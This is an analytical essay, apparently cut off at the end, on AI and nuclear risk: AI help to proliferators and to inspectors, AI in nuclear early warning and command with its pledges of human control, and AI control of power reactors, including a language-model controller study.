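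A more modest point about timing holds despite these objections. If concealment improves steadily while detection improves in bursts, an early upgrade to detection can be worth more than a larger one that arrives late. Allison and Herzog find that when P is rising steeply, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. That seems a good reason not to wait for the next crisis, even if one distrusts every number in the tables.

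### Can states absorb the technology?

The model leaves out failure, which is central to Montgomery's objection. He argues that states often obtain nuclear technology without managing to use it. Governments passed on sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success, and he thinks the A.Q. Khan smuggling network slowed the programmes it supplied. He expects the net effect of new technologies, including AI, to be small.

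Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each of which can go wrong. In diffusion, new users get access to the technology, unless other states prevent this with export controls, sabotage or closer monitoring. In adoption, they put it to regular use, which requires tacit knowledge, money, suitable industry and an organisation able to experiment. In integration, they change the existing programme to use the technology, which is hard if the programme is large and built around one method. In stabilisation, other states try to contain the effects through stronger norms, confidence-building measures or arms control. Poor government can also disrupt the process. Personal dictatorships seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but to succeed less often.

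Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery generalises from hardware. AI is a commercial product that people everywhere already use, so a state is likely to have skilled users before it decides to build a weapon. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. They add that AI can provide some of the tacit knowledge that earlier recipients of nuclear technology lacked, which held them back.

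This is a good reply about access and adoption. Montgomery also says very little about how AI could help proliferators, beyond mentioning that it could speed up the design of enrichment components. He otherwise discusses AI mainly as a tool for detection, so his pessimism about absorption is based almost entirely on other technologies.

The reply is less convincing about integration. Drone pilots could crash a cheap drone and fly a better one the same day. People building an enrichment plant get slower and more expensive feedback, and being good with a chatbot does not make them good at building the plant. It is also not obvious that AI would fix bad management. A human-level AI could tell a minister that two rival teams were wasting each other's time, but the engineers could too, and a regime that punishes engineers for unwelcome news may also ignore it when it comes from an AI.

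Both sides could be right about different countries. A well-run state with an advanced civilian nuclear industry could probably adopt AI easily, but it could also build a weapon without AI, so its main gain would be secrecy. A badly run state could gain more skill from AI but would find it harder to turn the advice into working equipment.

### AI for detecting secret programmes

Inspectors and intelligence services can use AI too. Shaw and colleagues describe software that uses satellite images to detect changes at sensitive sites, and systems that combine weak signs from several sources, such as a pattern of purchases. Inspectors could also use a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a facility, to prepare better questions before a visit. Green Savers' *Inteligência artificial poderá ajudar inspetores da ONU a detetar enriquecimento de urânio* (2026) reports that researchers at the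 University of Sharjah have developed an AI system that might help inspectors detect uranium enrichment.

According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and national intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. They report early promise in using AI to analyse satellite images that show heat, though automatic detection is still difficult when states disguise their facilities.

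Trials of AI for detecting proliferation have had mixed results. Montgomery cites one attempt to find signs of proliferation in news articles with machine learning. It missed risks that analysts already knew about. He also warns that users may distrust AI systems that break easily and cannot explain their results. A government that wants to accuse another of building a bomb needs evidence it can show to others.

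Secret programmes are also hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose 10 shipments out of 100,000 belong to a weapons programme, and an AI system flags 9 of them along with 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Analysts would receive about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real ones. They would still not have to examine the other 99,000 shipments, and a human-level AI could read the paperwork behind each alarm. The IAEA has few analysts, so it might gain as much from that kind of help as a proliferator would.

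This possibility does not fit easily with Allison and Herzog's model, in which concealment improves smoothly because it draws on commercial AI. The software that analyses images and trade records could draw on the same AI, and governments can update it without launching a new satellite. Allison and Herzog accept that AI might greatly improve surveillance, but they expect slow steps because promising methods can go unused for years while agencies deal with validation rules, commercial secrecy and objections about sovereignty.

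Recent diplomacy supports them on this. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* criticises members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for sidelining AI-assisted monitoring at a preparatory meeting in 2025. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the treaty's 2026 review conference removed all mention of AI from the draft final document, and that the conference still failed to agree on a final document. But national intelligence agencies do not need such agreements and may adopt AI monitoring tools much sooner.

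AI can also help to mislead inspectors. Montgomery notes that governments could use fabricated images and disinformation as cover, and that they learn from public satellite analysis which kinds of site are easy to find. But hiding is harder than searching in one respect, because a searcher may need to find only one of all the traces that a secret programme has to cover for years.

Inspectors also need access, which better software cannot provide. Folha de Pernambuco's *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying in September that his inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power station in June. He said the agency lacked information about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared. A government that shuts inspectors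 out can lower D without any help from AI, although Allison and Herzog's model only allows D to rise.

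## The view that the greater danger is AI in nuclear command and control

In a state that already has nuclear weapons, a serious mistake in the warning system could lead to a nuclear attack without any of the steps that hold a proliferator back. Most people who take this view worry that leaders would order a launch because AI had given them a false picture of events or left them too little time to question it. They do not expect AI to launch weapons on its own.

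On this view, even a mediocre model could be dangerous in a warning system if officials trusted it too much, whereas a proliferator gains only from good advice. The damage could also be far greater, because the largest existing arsenals hold thousands of weapons, while a new nuclear state would start with one or a few.

None of this shows that AI makes nuclear war much more likely. Governments have kept missiles on alert for decades, and they had false alarms long before machine learning. As with uplift, the relevant measure is how AI changes the risk compared with the semi-automated systems and fallible officers that states rely on now.

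### Where AI could enter

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, ranks possible uses of AI in an essay that the Federation of American Scientists published with its roundtable report. He puts early warning near the safer end. AI could compare a suspected launch with records of earlier ones and add intelligence about an adversary's readiness. Long accepts that AI could cause a false alarm, but thinks the risk is probably modest compared with the risk of one from the present system.

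AI is already used in intelligence and planning. The US agency that analyses satellite images uses machine learning for much of the first sorting, because there are too many images for people to look at. Much American targeting, nuclear and conventional, is based on those images. Long says this use of AI has caused no risky results so far and might prevent mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. He thinks AI could also help draw up new attack options during a crisis, but warns that receiving options rapidly could cause trouble for the people who have to choose.

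AI advice to leaders is harder to rank. An American president has a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, the "Black Book". Long imagines replacing it in small steps. The first is a tablet with the same pages, followed by links to databases, then software that predicts what the president is trying to find out, and finally software that recommends a course of action. Each step might be reasonable, but Long thinks each probably adds risk. It is difficult to say at which step the president starts taking advice.

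Long considers AI low-risk for maintenance, logistics and finding working communication links after an attack has damaged some of them. He is much more wary of letting AI reassign missiles to targets during a war, even if a president has to authorise it first. This could make an arsenal more efficient and perhaps let a state deploy fewer weapons, but the AI would redesign an attack faster than anyone could review it.

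Only the last of these uses comes close to letting AI decide on a launch. The others affect the information given to the person who decides. Suppose a president reads an AI-written summary of an AI-assisted warning and picks one of three options that software drafted. The president still has full authority over the launch, but has almost no independent information about whether it is justified.

### Would a government hand over the decision?

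The Soviet Union came close to doing so without modern AI when it built Perimeter, a semi-automated system often nicknamed "Dead Hand". Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, Perimeter would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. Long explains that the United States dealt with the possible loss of its leaders by having a clear line of succession and delegating authority to commanders. Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate.

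Long thinks a leader with similar fears might one day want an AI that imitates his judgement to take over if he died. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, whose article in *Survival* is the subject of RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, notes that some experts already favour an AI version of Dead Hand, arguing that an enemy is less likely to attack if retaliation is certain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation highly risky and advises states to avoid it.

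AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine. Perimeter is some evidence against such a general claim, although it was a backup that someone had to switch on. The essay may still be right about most governments, but it also argues that AI could already be making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

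### False alarms and rare events

Miscalculation is a particular danger in early warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. That would be an extraordinarily reliable system. Yet most of its alarms would be false:

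chance that an alarm is real = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 9%

In a billion days there would be about 1,000 real attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The system detects 99.9% of attacks | 9% |
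| False alarms are ten times rarer | 50% |
| A second, independent system has to agree | 91% |
| A crisis makes an attack 1,000 times likelier | 99% |

The fourth row assumes that the second system would confirm 99 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. The second system makes a large difference, but only if the two systems fail for different reasons. An AI that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment could remove much of this protection, as could using two models trained on the same records. Officials might then mistake a single error for two independent confirmations.

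The last row shows that an alarm deserves more belief in a severe crisis, so officers cannot dismiss every warning as a probable fault. But someone has to judge how severe the crisis is, and if AI-assisted intelligence exaggerates the danger, officials will be more likely to believe a false alarm. The table is also based on the assumption that false alarms are no more common in a crisis. That may be wrong, because unusual military activity gives a warning system more to misread.

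One incident from the Cold War shows how people have dealt with such alarms. On 5 October 1960, according to RTVI's account of Orlando's article, a radar station in Greenland warned North American air defence, with 99.9 per cent certainty, of a Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. The station corrected the mistake before anyone had briefed the president.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet early-warning officer, received a warning of five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to alert his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he did not report it as an attack. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. This is a guess, because they never had to decide, and they might have waited for other evidence.

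Orlando uses these cases to argue for keeping human judgement in deterrence, but they seem to be stronger evidence for leaving time to think and for checking an alarm against information from outside the warning system. A modern AI might well notice that five missiles make no sense as a first strike, but it would be less help with a false alarm that looked like the attack its designers expected. A model could learn from the many recorded missile launches, but there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks, so nobody can measure whether it would detect 99 per cent of such attacks.

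Human judgement might also get worse once a good machine is available. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's information or advice over one's own judgement. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball expects this bias to be a particular danger for decision-makers under stress. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

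Suppose an old warning system produces 100 false alarms and its operators catch 90 of them. A new AI system produces only 50, but it is right so often that operators come to trust it and catch only 25. The number of false alarms that get past them rises from 10 to 25, even though the system itself is more accurate. These figures are invented too, and the effect could be smaller, but they show why testing the AI alone cannot establish that it makes warning safer.

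### What is known about AI in nuclear forces in 2026

US officials say openly that organisations responsible for nuclear weapons use AI. Kimball quotes the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The commander mentioned analysing large streams of data, which could mean anything from sorting images to helping plan strikes. His predecessor said in 2024 that advanced AI gave the United States an advantage in making decisions.

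Agahi describes two projects that are closer to early warning. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. Neither project is evidence that an AI model now assesses nuclear attacks. Scharre and Depp think nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon, but mention cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one area where work has continued.

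Militaries already use AI for intelligence, targeting and decision support in conventional wars, including in Ukraine and Iran. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that such tools could influence how leaders interpret a nuclear crisis. Agahi writes that AI greatly reduced the US military's targeting time in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi also cites a strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

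Much less is public about other countries. Kimball says that China and Russia, like the United States, are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, but gives no examples of systems they use. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the US National Security Council under President Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret. Outsiders can therefore say that AI supports work connected with nuclear forces, at least in the United States, but not how much weight an AI assessment would carry during an attack.

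### What governments have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known promise on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, but he considered it a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step.

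It was narrower than what the United States had already promised. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on the review, told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea odd when he first suggested it in 2021, and that the sentence got in almost because they had more pressing concerns.

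Kimball quotes several of the other commitments, which differ in what they require humans to control.

| Commitment | What humans are to control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| US legislation, 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions |
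| US and Chinese leaders, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI |
| Russian report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | The nuclear field in general, where human judgement is to have a "decisive role" |
| US report to the same conference, 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |

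A government could honour the US-China statement while AI produced all the information on which its leader decided. The word "informing" in the American promise appears to rule that out, but the promise does not specify what a human has to do. If software discards 99 per cent of satellite images and an analyst looks at the rest, the analyst is in the loop but may never see the image that mattered.

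The General Assembly first tried to deal with AI in nuclear command and control in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI-assisted systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use on their own. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against this one.

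The United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Both also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The American delegation said the broader text risked leading to global governance and central control of an important technology. A state can support human control and still object to a UN process on it, but the votes suggest that these governments want to decide for themselves what their promises mean.

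Voluntary statements can also weaken without much notice. Kimball points out that the first draft of a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included the language on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version omits it. However, the American report of 2026, issued under a different administration, repeats the broad promise of 2022.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

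Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to account. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that preventing AI from taking independent control does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that the main international efforts on military AI do not adequately cover software that supports human decisions.

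A human is a real safeguard only if they have information that does not all come from the AI, enough time to use it, and permission to disagree with the AI. An officer with two minutes, one screen and a duty to pass on every alarm would be a weak safeguard, even though this arrangement would satisfy most of the promises in the table.

Time may be the hardest of these to protect. Orlando notes that an intercontinental missile arrives in less than 30 minutes, and that neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have even less time. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels make governments act with more restraint. Military planners usually present speed as a reason to adopt AI.

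A strict version of the principle could also make a warning system slower and cause it to miss things that software would catch, if people had to check every item that AI helped to process. McGuire told ChinaTalk that it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. He wants AI throughout early warning and detection, with the president alone deciding whether to use the weapons.

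### The case that AI could make warning safer

There is also a safety argument for McGuire's position, because leaving existing warning systems as they are is a risk if they are prone to false alarms. Agahi describes three ways AI could help. It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches, and spot readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so detecting broken sensors could be valuable even if AI did nothing else.

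AI could also give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists this among the stabilising effects of processing satellite and radar data faster. For example, if a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 to assess the warning, a leader has at most 15 minutes to decide. Cutting the assessment to 4 minutes would raise that limit to 21.

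Whether leaders would get those extra minutes depends on how governments use the time saved. They could use it to telephone the other side or wait for data from a second sensor. With the same technology, they could instead write plans that assume a faster response, and an adversary that expected this might speed up its own response.

The case for AI is strongest where engineers can test the system on plenty of real data and people can check its answer another way, as in detecting faulty sensors. It is weaker where the AI has to judge intent. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether the launch is a threat. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly sees benefits in planning and predictive maintenance but insists on human judgement in critical decisions.

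Long's comparison with the present system is reasonable, but he gives no figures for either kind of false alarm, and automation bias could cancel some of the improvement. The benefits of AI in warning, like most of the dangers, are plausible but not yet demonstrated in public.

### Could AI expose an enemy's forces to a first strike?

AI might also make nuclear war more likely without being part of anyone's command system. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, usually with missiles on submarines or mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find. If AI could find them, a state might think it could disarm its enemy in a first strike.

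Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could enable a state to find and destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear forces and intercept whatever survived. Pimpale says this has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford large networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices.

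His figures do not quite support his conclusion. He imagines a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile, and reverses the advantage by cutting the interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, whereas the tenfold one he forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same. He also uses the accounts of two rocket companies to show how much AI could save. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so if AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing, where some of the work is also intellectual but much is physical. A nuclear weapons programme faces the same difficulty, but in a poorer country with worse factories.

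An attacker also needs near-certain success against each target. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99 per cent raises the chance of destroying all ten to about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives to retaliate with nuclear missiles.

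Fear of a first strike could do harm even if the strike would fail. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also warned that using AI to track nuclear forces continuously could be destabilising, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. This part of the argument seems much stronger than the forecast about costs, because it only requires a government to be unsure what its rival can do.

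The New Republic connects the danger with "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or military strikes to try to stop a missile before it takes off. Such operations depend on predicting what an enemy will do. The magazine reports that software from the company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, about 25,000 of them accurate. Without knowing what the software was predicting, one can infer very little from this 78 per cent success rate about how well it would predict nuclear launches, because rare events are much harder to predict than common ones. Company officials say the software has also helped calm a crisis by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others might have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

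### Fail-safe reviews and operational rules

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to let officials check that promises of human control are kept. Williams recommends fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and that governments can test them adequately. New reviews would therefore have to cover intelligence and decision-support tools as well as the equipment that carries launch orders.

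A state can carry out a fail-safe review of its own nuclear forces without a treaty or an enemy's cooperation, and can keep the details secret. That makes these reviews more practical than most arms control, but other countries would have to take the results on trust.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that testing cover issues including false alarms, deliberate manipulation, changes in a model's performance over time, and how well people and AI work together under realistic conditions. It also wants barriers against "function creep", so that a tool approved for maintenance or image sorting could not be moved into more sensitive work without a new review, tests and authorisation. These barriers matter because AI may well enter nuclear decisions through a series of small changes that nobody regards as a decision about nuclear weapons.

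Testing has a limit that better funding would not remove. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 100,000, engineers would need to watch it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. They can replay old data and simulate attacks, but they must then trust that the simulations resemble a real crisis. Shanahan writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a crisis, and that exercises are crucial but insufficient. He thinks there may be no better case for applying the precautionary principle.

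Kimball therefore proposes keeping AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and not using AI to select nuclear targets. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly to a group of experts on the AI they use, and to submit to independent audits. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Physical separation is a clear rule, but it would not stop a false AI assessment from persuading a president. Reports and audits could catch more if states were willing to reveal how their warning systems work, but they have strong reasons not to.

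Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation does not depend on knowing what is in anyone's software. A government that can wait several hours before responding has time to discover that an alarm was false, whatever caused it. But leaders must believe their weapons would survive the wait, and fear of AI-assisted tracking could make them less willing to delay.

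## The view that AI in control of reactors is a danger of its own

A nuclear reactor contains enough radioactive material for a serious accident, so AI could contribute to one without anyone intending harm. Critics worry that AI would mishandle a plant in unfamiliar conditions, and that relying on it would erode the skill and careful analysis that keep plants safe. The usual reply is that separate protective equipment would catch a bad decision whether AI or a person made it.

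### How people control a reactor

A power reactor splits atoms at a steady rate and uses the heat to make steam. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators and automatic equipment regulate the power mainly by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, into or out of the core. Fully inserting the rods stops the chain reaction within seconds.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of earlier fission continue to decay. They give off about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power at first and less than 1 per cent a day later. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that means about 180 megawatts just after shutdown and perhaps 15 the next day. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as intended after an earthquake, but a tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted.

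The normal control system keeps power, temperature and pressure where the operators want them. The reactor protection system is separate equipment that shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a set limit, whatever the normal controls are doing. Other safety equipment provides emergency cooling, and most power reactors sit inside a strong containment structure.

A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon. Its fuel contains too little of the isotope that splits most easily, and a runaway reaction would melt or scatter the fuel long before it could release energy on that scale. Steam or hydrogen can still blow a reactor building apart, as happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes the three levels that risk analysts consider: damage to the core, escape of radiation from the containment, and illness or death among people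 exposed. A serious release is an accident that reaches the second level and contaminates land or threatens people outside the plant.

### What AI does in plants in 2026

Automatic reactor control is much older than modern AI. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Canadian-designed CANDU reactors regulate their power with many simple controllers that respond in proportion to how far a reading is from its target. Engineers can work out in advance how such a controller will respond to any reading. A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples, or from trial and error in a simulator, so engineers have to discover much of that behaviour by testing.

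The table grades the possible roles by how directly the AI's output affects the reactor.

| Role | What the AI's output changes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | What staff read | In use at US plants |
| Forecasting and maintenance advice | When staff adjust or repair equipment | Developed with plant operators |
| Operator support | What an operator does next | On trial in test rigs |
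| Closed-loop control | The position of a control rod, without waiting for a person | On trial in simulators and at one research reactor |
| Remote operation with few staff | Almost everything in normal running | Proposed |

Searching documents is by far the most common use of AI at reactors. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon offered US reactor operators an assistant called NIVA, which finds technical guidance and reports of past problems. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. According to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese account of IEEE Spectrum's reporting, the operators of nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI tools during the year, and most accepted.

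Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which would be closer to operational control because staff could use it to decide what is wrong with a machine. The company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told IEEE Spectrum that he did not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term.

Forecasting brings AI a step closer to controlling the reactor. Constellation and another US operator, Southern Nuclear, worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on software that forecasts how close a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. If operators change the power because of a forecast, the software plays a part in operational control.

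*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4o read data from a test rig and recommended a sequence of control steps to the operator, including which temperatures to watch and where to pause. The operator made the decisions.

The most advanced demonstration took place at PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that researchers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power in real time by moving an auxiliary control rod, without anyone at the site moving rods by hand. They first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The reactor's own safety systems could still override the controls.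 The laboratory gave no performance figures and did not make clear whether the learned model moved the real rod or only a simulated one.

Other projects are still mainly in simulation. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies, January 2026) describes tests of neural networks on a digital twin of a microreactor, a very small reactor for places such as remote sites. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) lists GE Vernova among the companies due to use MARVEL, a planned microreactor in Idaho. GE Vernova plans to use it to demonstrate remote and autonomous operation.

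Some officials want to go much further. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA plan to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that Rian Bahran, a senior reactor official at the US Department of Energy, showed a slide estimating less than 5 per cent "human intervention during normal operations" for AI-controlled plants. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a plan in July for using AI at every stage from reactor design to decommissioning.

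### An experiment with a language model as the controller

In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could change a reactor's power. They trained a very small model, with 360 million parameters, on examples from a simulator of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type. Each example gave a starting power, a target power and a command setting how far, when and how fast two groups of control rods would move.

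They then gave the model 2,000 new power changes. It wrote one command for each, the simulator carried it out, and the researchers compared the final power with the target. The table shows how often the final power fell within each margin of the target.

| Training examples | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
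| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

A simple rule that moved the rods in proportion to the required change came within 5 per cent of the target in 40.7 per cent of runs. A version with six settings for different kinds of change did so in 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues say that better conventional controllers exist and that they have not yet compared their model with those.

The best model succeeded at the 5 per cent margin in every run that required a power change of more than 10 per cent, but in only 86 per cent of runs with smaller changes. The 86 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a controller that did nothing would also succeed whenever the required change was under 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues also report a worst error of under 2 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 53 runs that missed the target by more than 5 per cent.

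At one power change a day, a failure rate of 2.6 per cent would mean nine or ten misses a year. A miss of this size is not an accident, and protective equipment would shut the reactor down if the power passed a safety limit. But the runs were easy in important respects. The rods always started in the same positions, the simulated plant had no faulty sensors, and the model could not correct its command once the rods began to move. Even under those conditions, 2,000 runs without an error above 10 per cent show only that such errors probably occur less often than about once in 700 runs.

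Lee and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the model as a possible component of a larger system with monitoring and protection. They also found that in 76 per cent of runs it moved only one particular group of rods, although only 30 per cent of its training examples did so and nobody had told it to favour that group. This behaviour may have been sensible, but engineers could not have predicted it from the training examples.

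### The case for concern and the usual reply

Nuclear plants rarely have accidents, so an AI trained on their records would see very few. Simulators can supply more, but only of kinds somebody has thought to simulate. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) reports that a learned controller beat the industry standard at adjusting a microreactor's power, especially in imperfect conditions. The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the imperfections. Agarwal's project proposes harder tests at PUR-1, including drifting sensors, false data, a lost connection and an unexpected change in the chain reaction.

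People also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A fair test would compare an AI with a real crew working from confusing instruments. An AI that was right more often than the crew could make a plant safer even if it sometimes failed badly.

Opacity makes such a comparison harder. Zaremba argues that nuclear safety requires transparency that today's large language models lack. If engineers cannot say why a controller made a good decision, they have less reason to expect another good one when conditions change. Some developers seem unsure that the risk is worth taking. Agarwal's project surveyed reactor developers, equipment suppliers and universities, among others, and AI was rated necessary for autonomous operation in only 21 per cent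 of the 47 responses. The other respondents may still think AI useful, but they evidently believe that simpler automation would be enough.

A large part of autonomy's appeal is that it requires fewer staff, since a very small reactor cannot earn enough to pay for a large crew. But operators who seldom intervene get little practice, and the situations in which they had to take over would tend to be difficult. Bahran's estimate covers only normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that the plan was "even more ambitious (and dangerous)" than what officials had advertised.

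The reply is that a controller does not have to be perfect if it cannot override the protection system. A protection system can be much simpler than a controller, because it only has to shut the reactor down when a measurement passes a limit. Engineers can test it thoroughly without understanding the AI. The PUR-1 demonstration followed this principle.

Passive safety strengthens the reply. Some reactor designs remove heat by natural circulation, without pumps, outside power or action by operators. Gravity drives the circulation, and a mistaken command cannot switch it off. The reactors with the most ambitious plans for AI control also tend to be small, and a smaller reactor generally contains less radioactive material to release. The microreactor in the January tests would produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat, hundreds of times less than a large power reactor, and its designers call it "walk-away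 safe".

### When control and protection fail together

How much comfort the protection system offers depends on whether it really is independent of the controller. Take a plant, with invented figures, where the controls develop a dangerous fault once in ten years and the protection system fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the two failures are unrelated:

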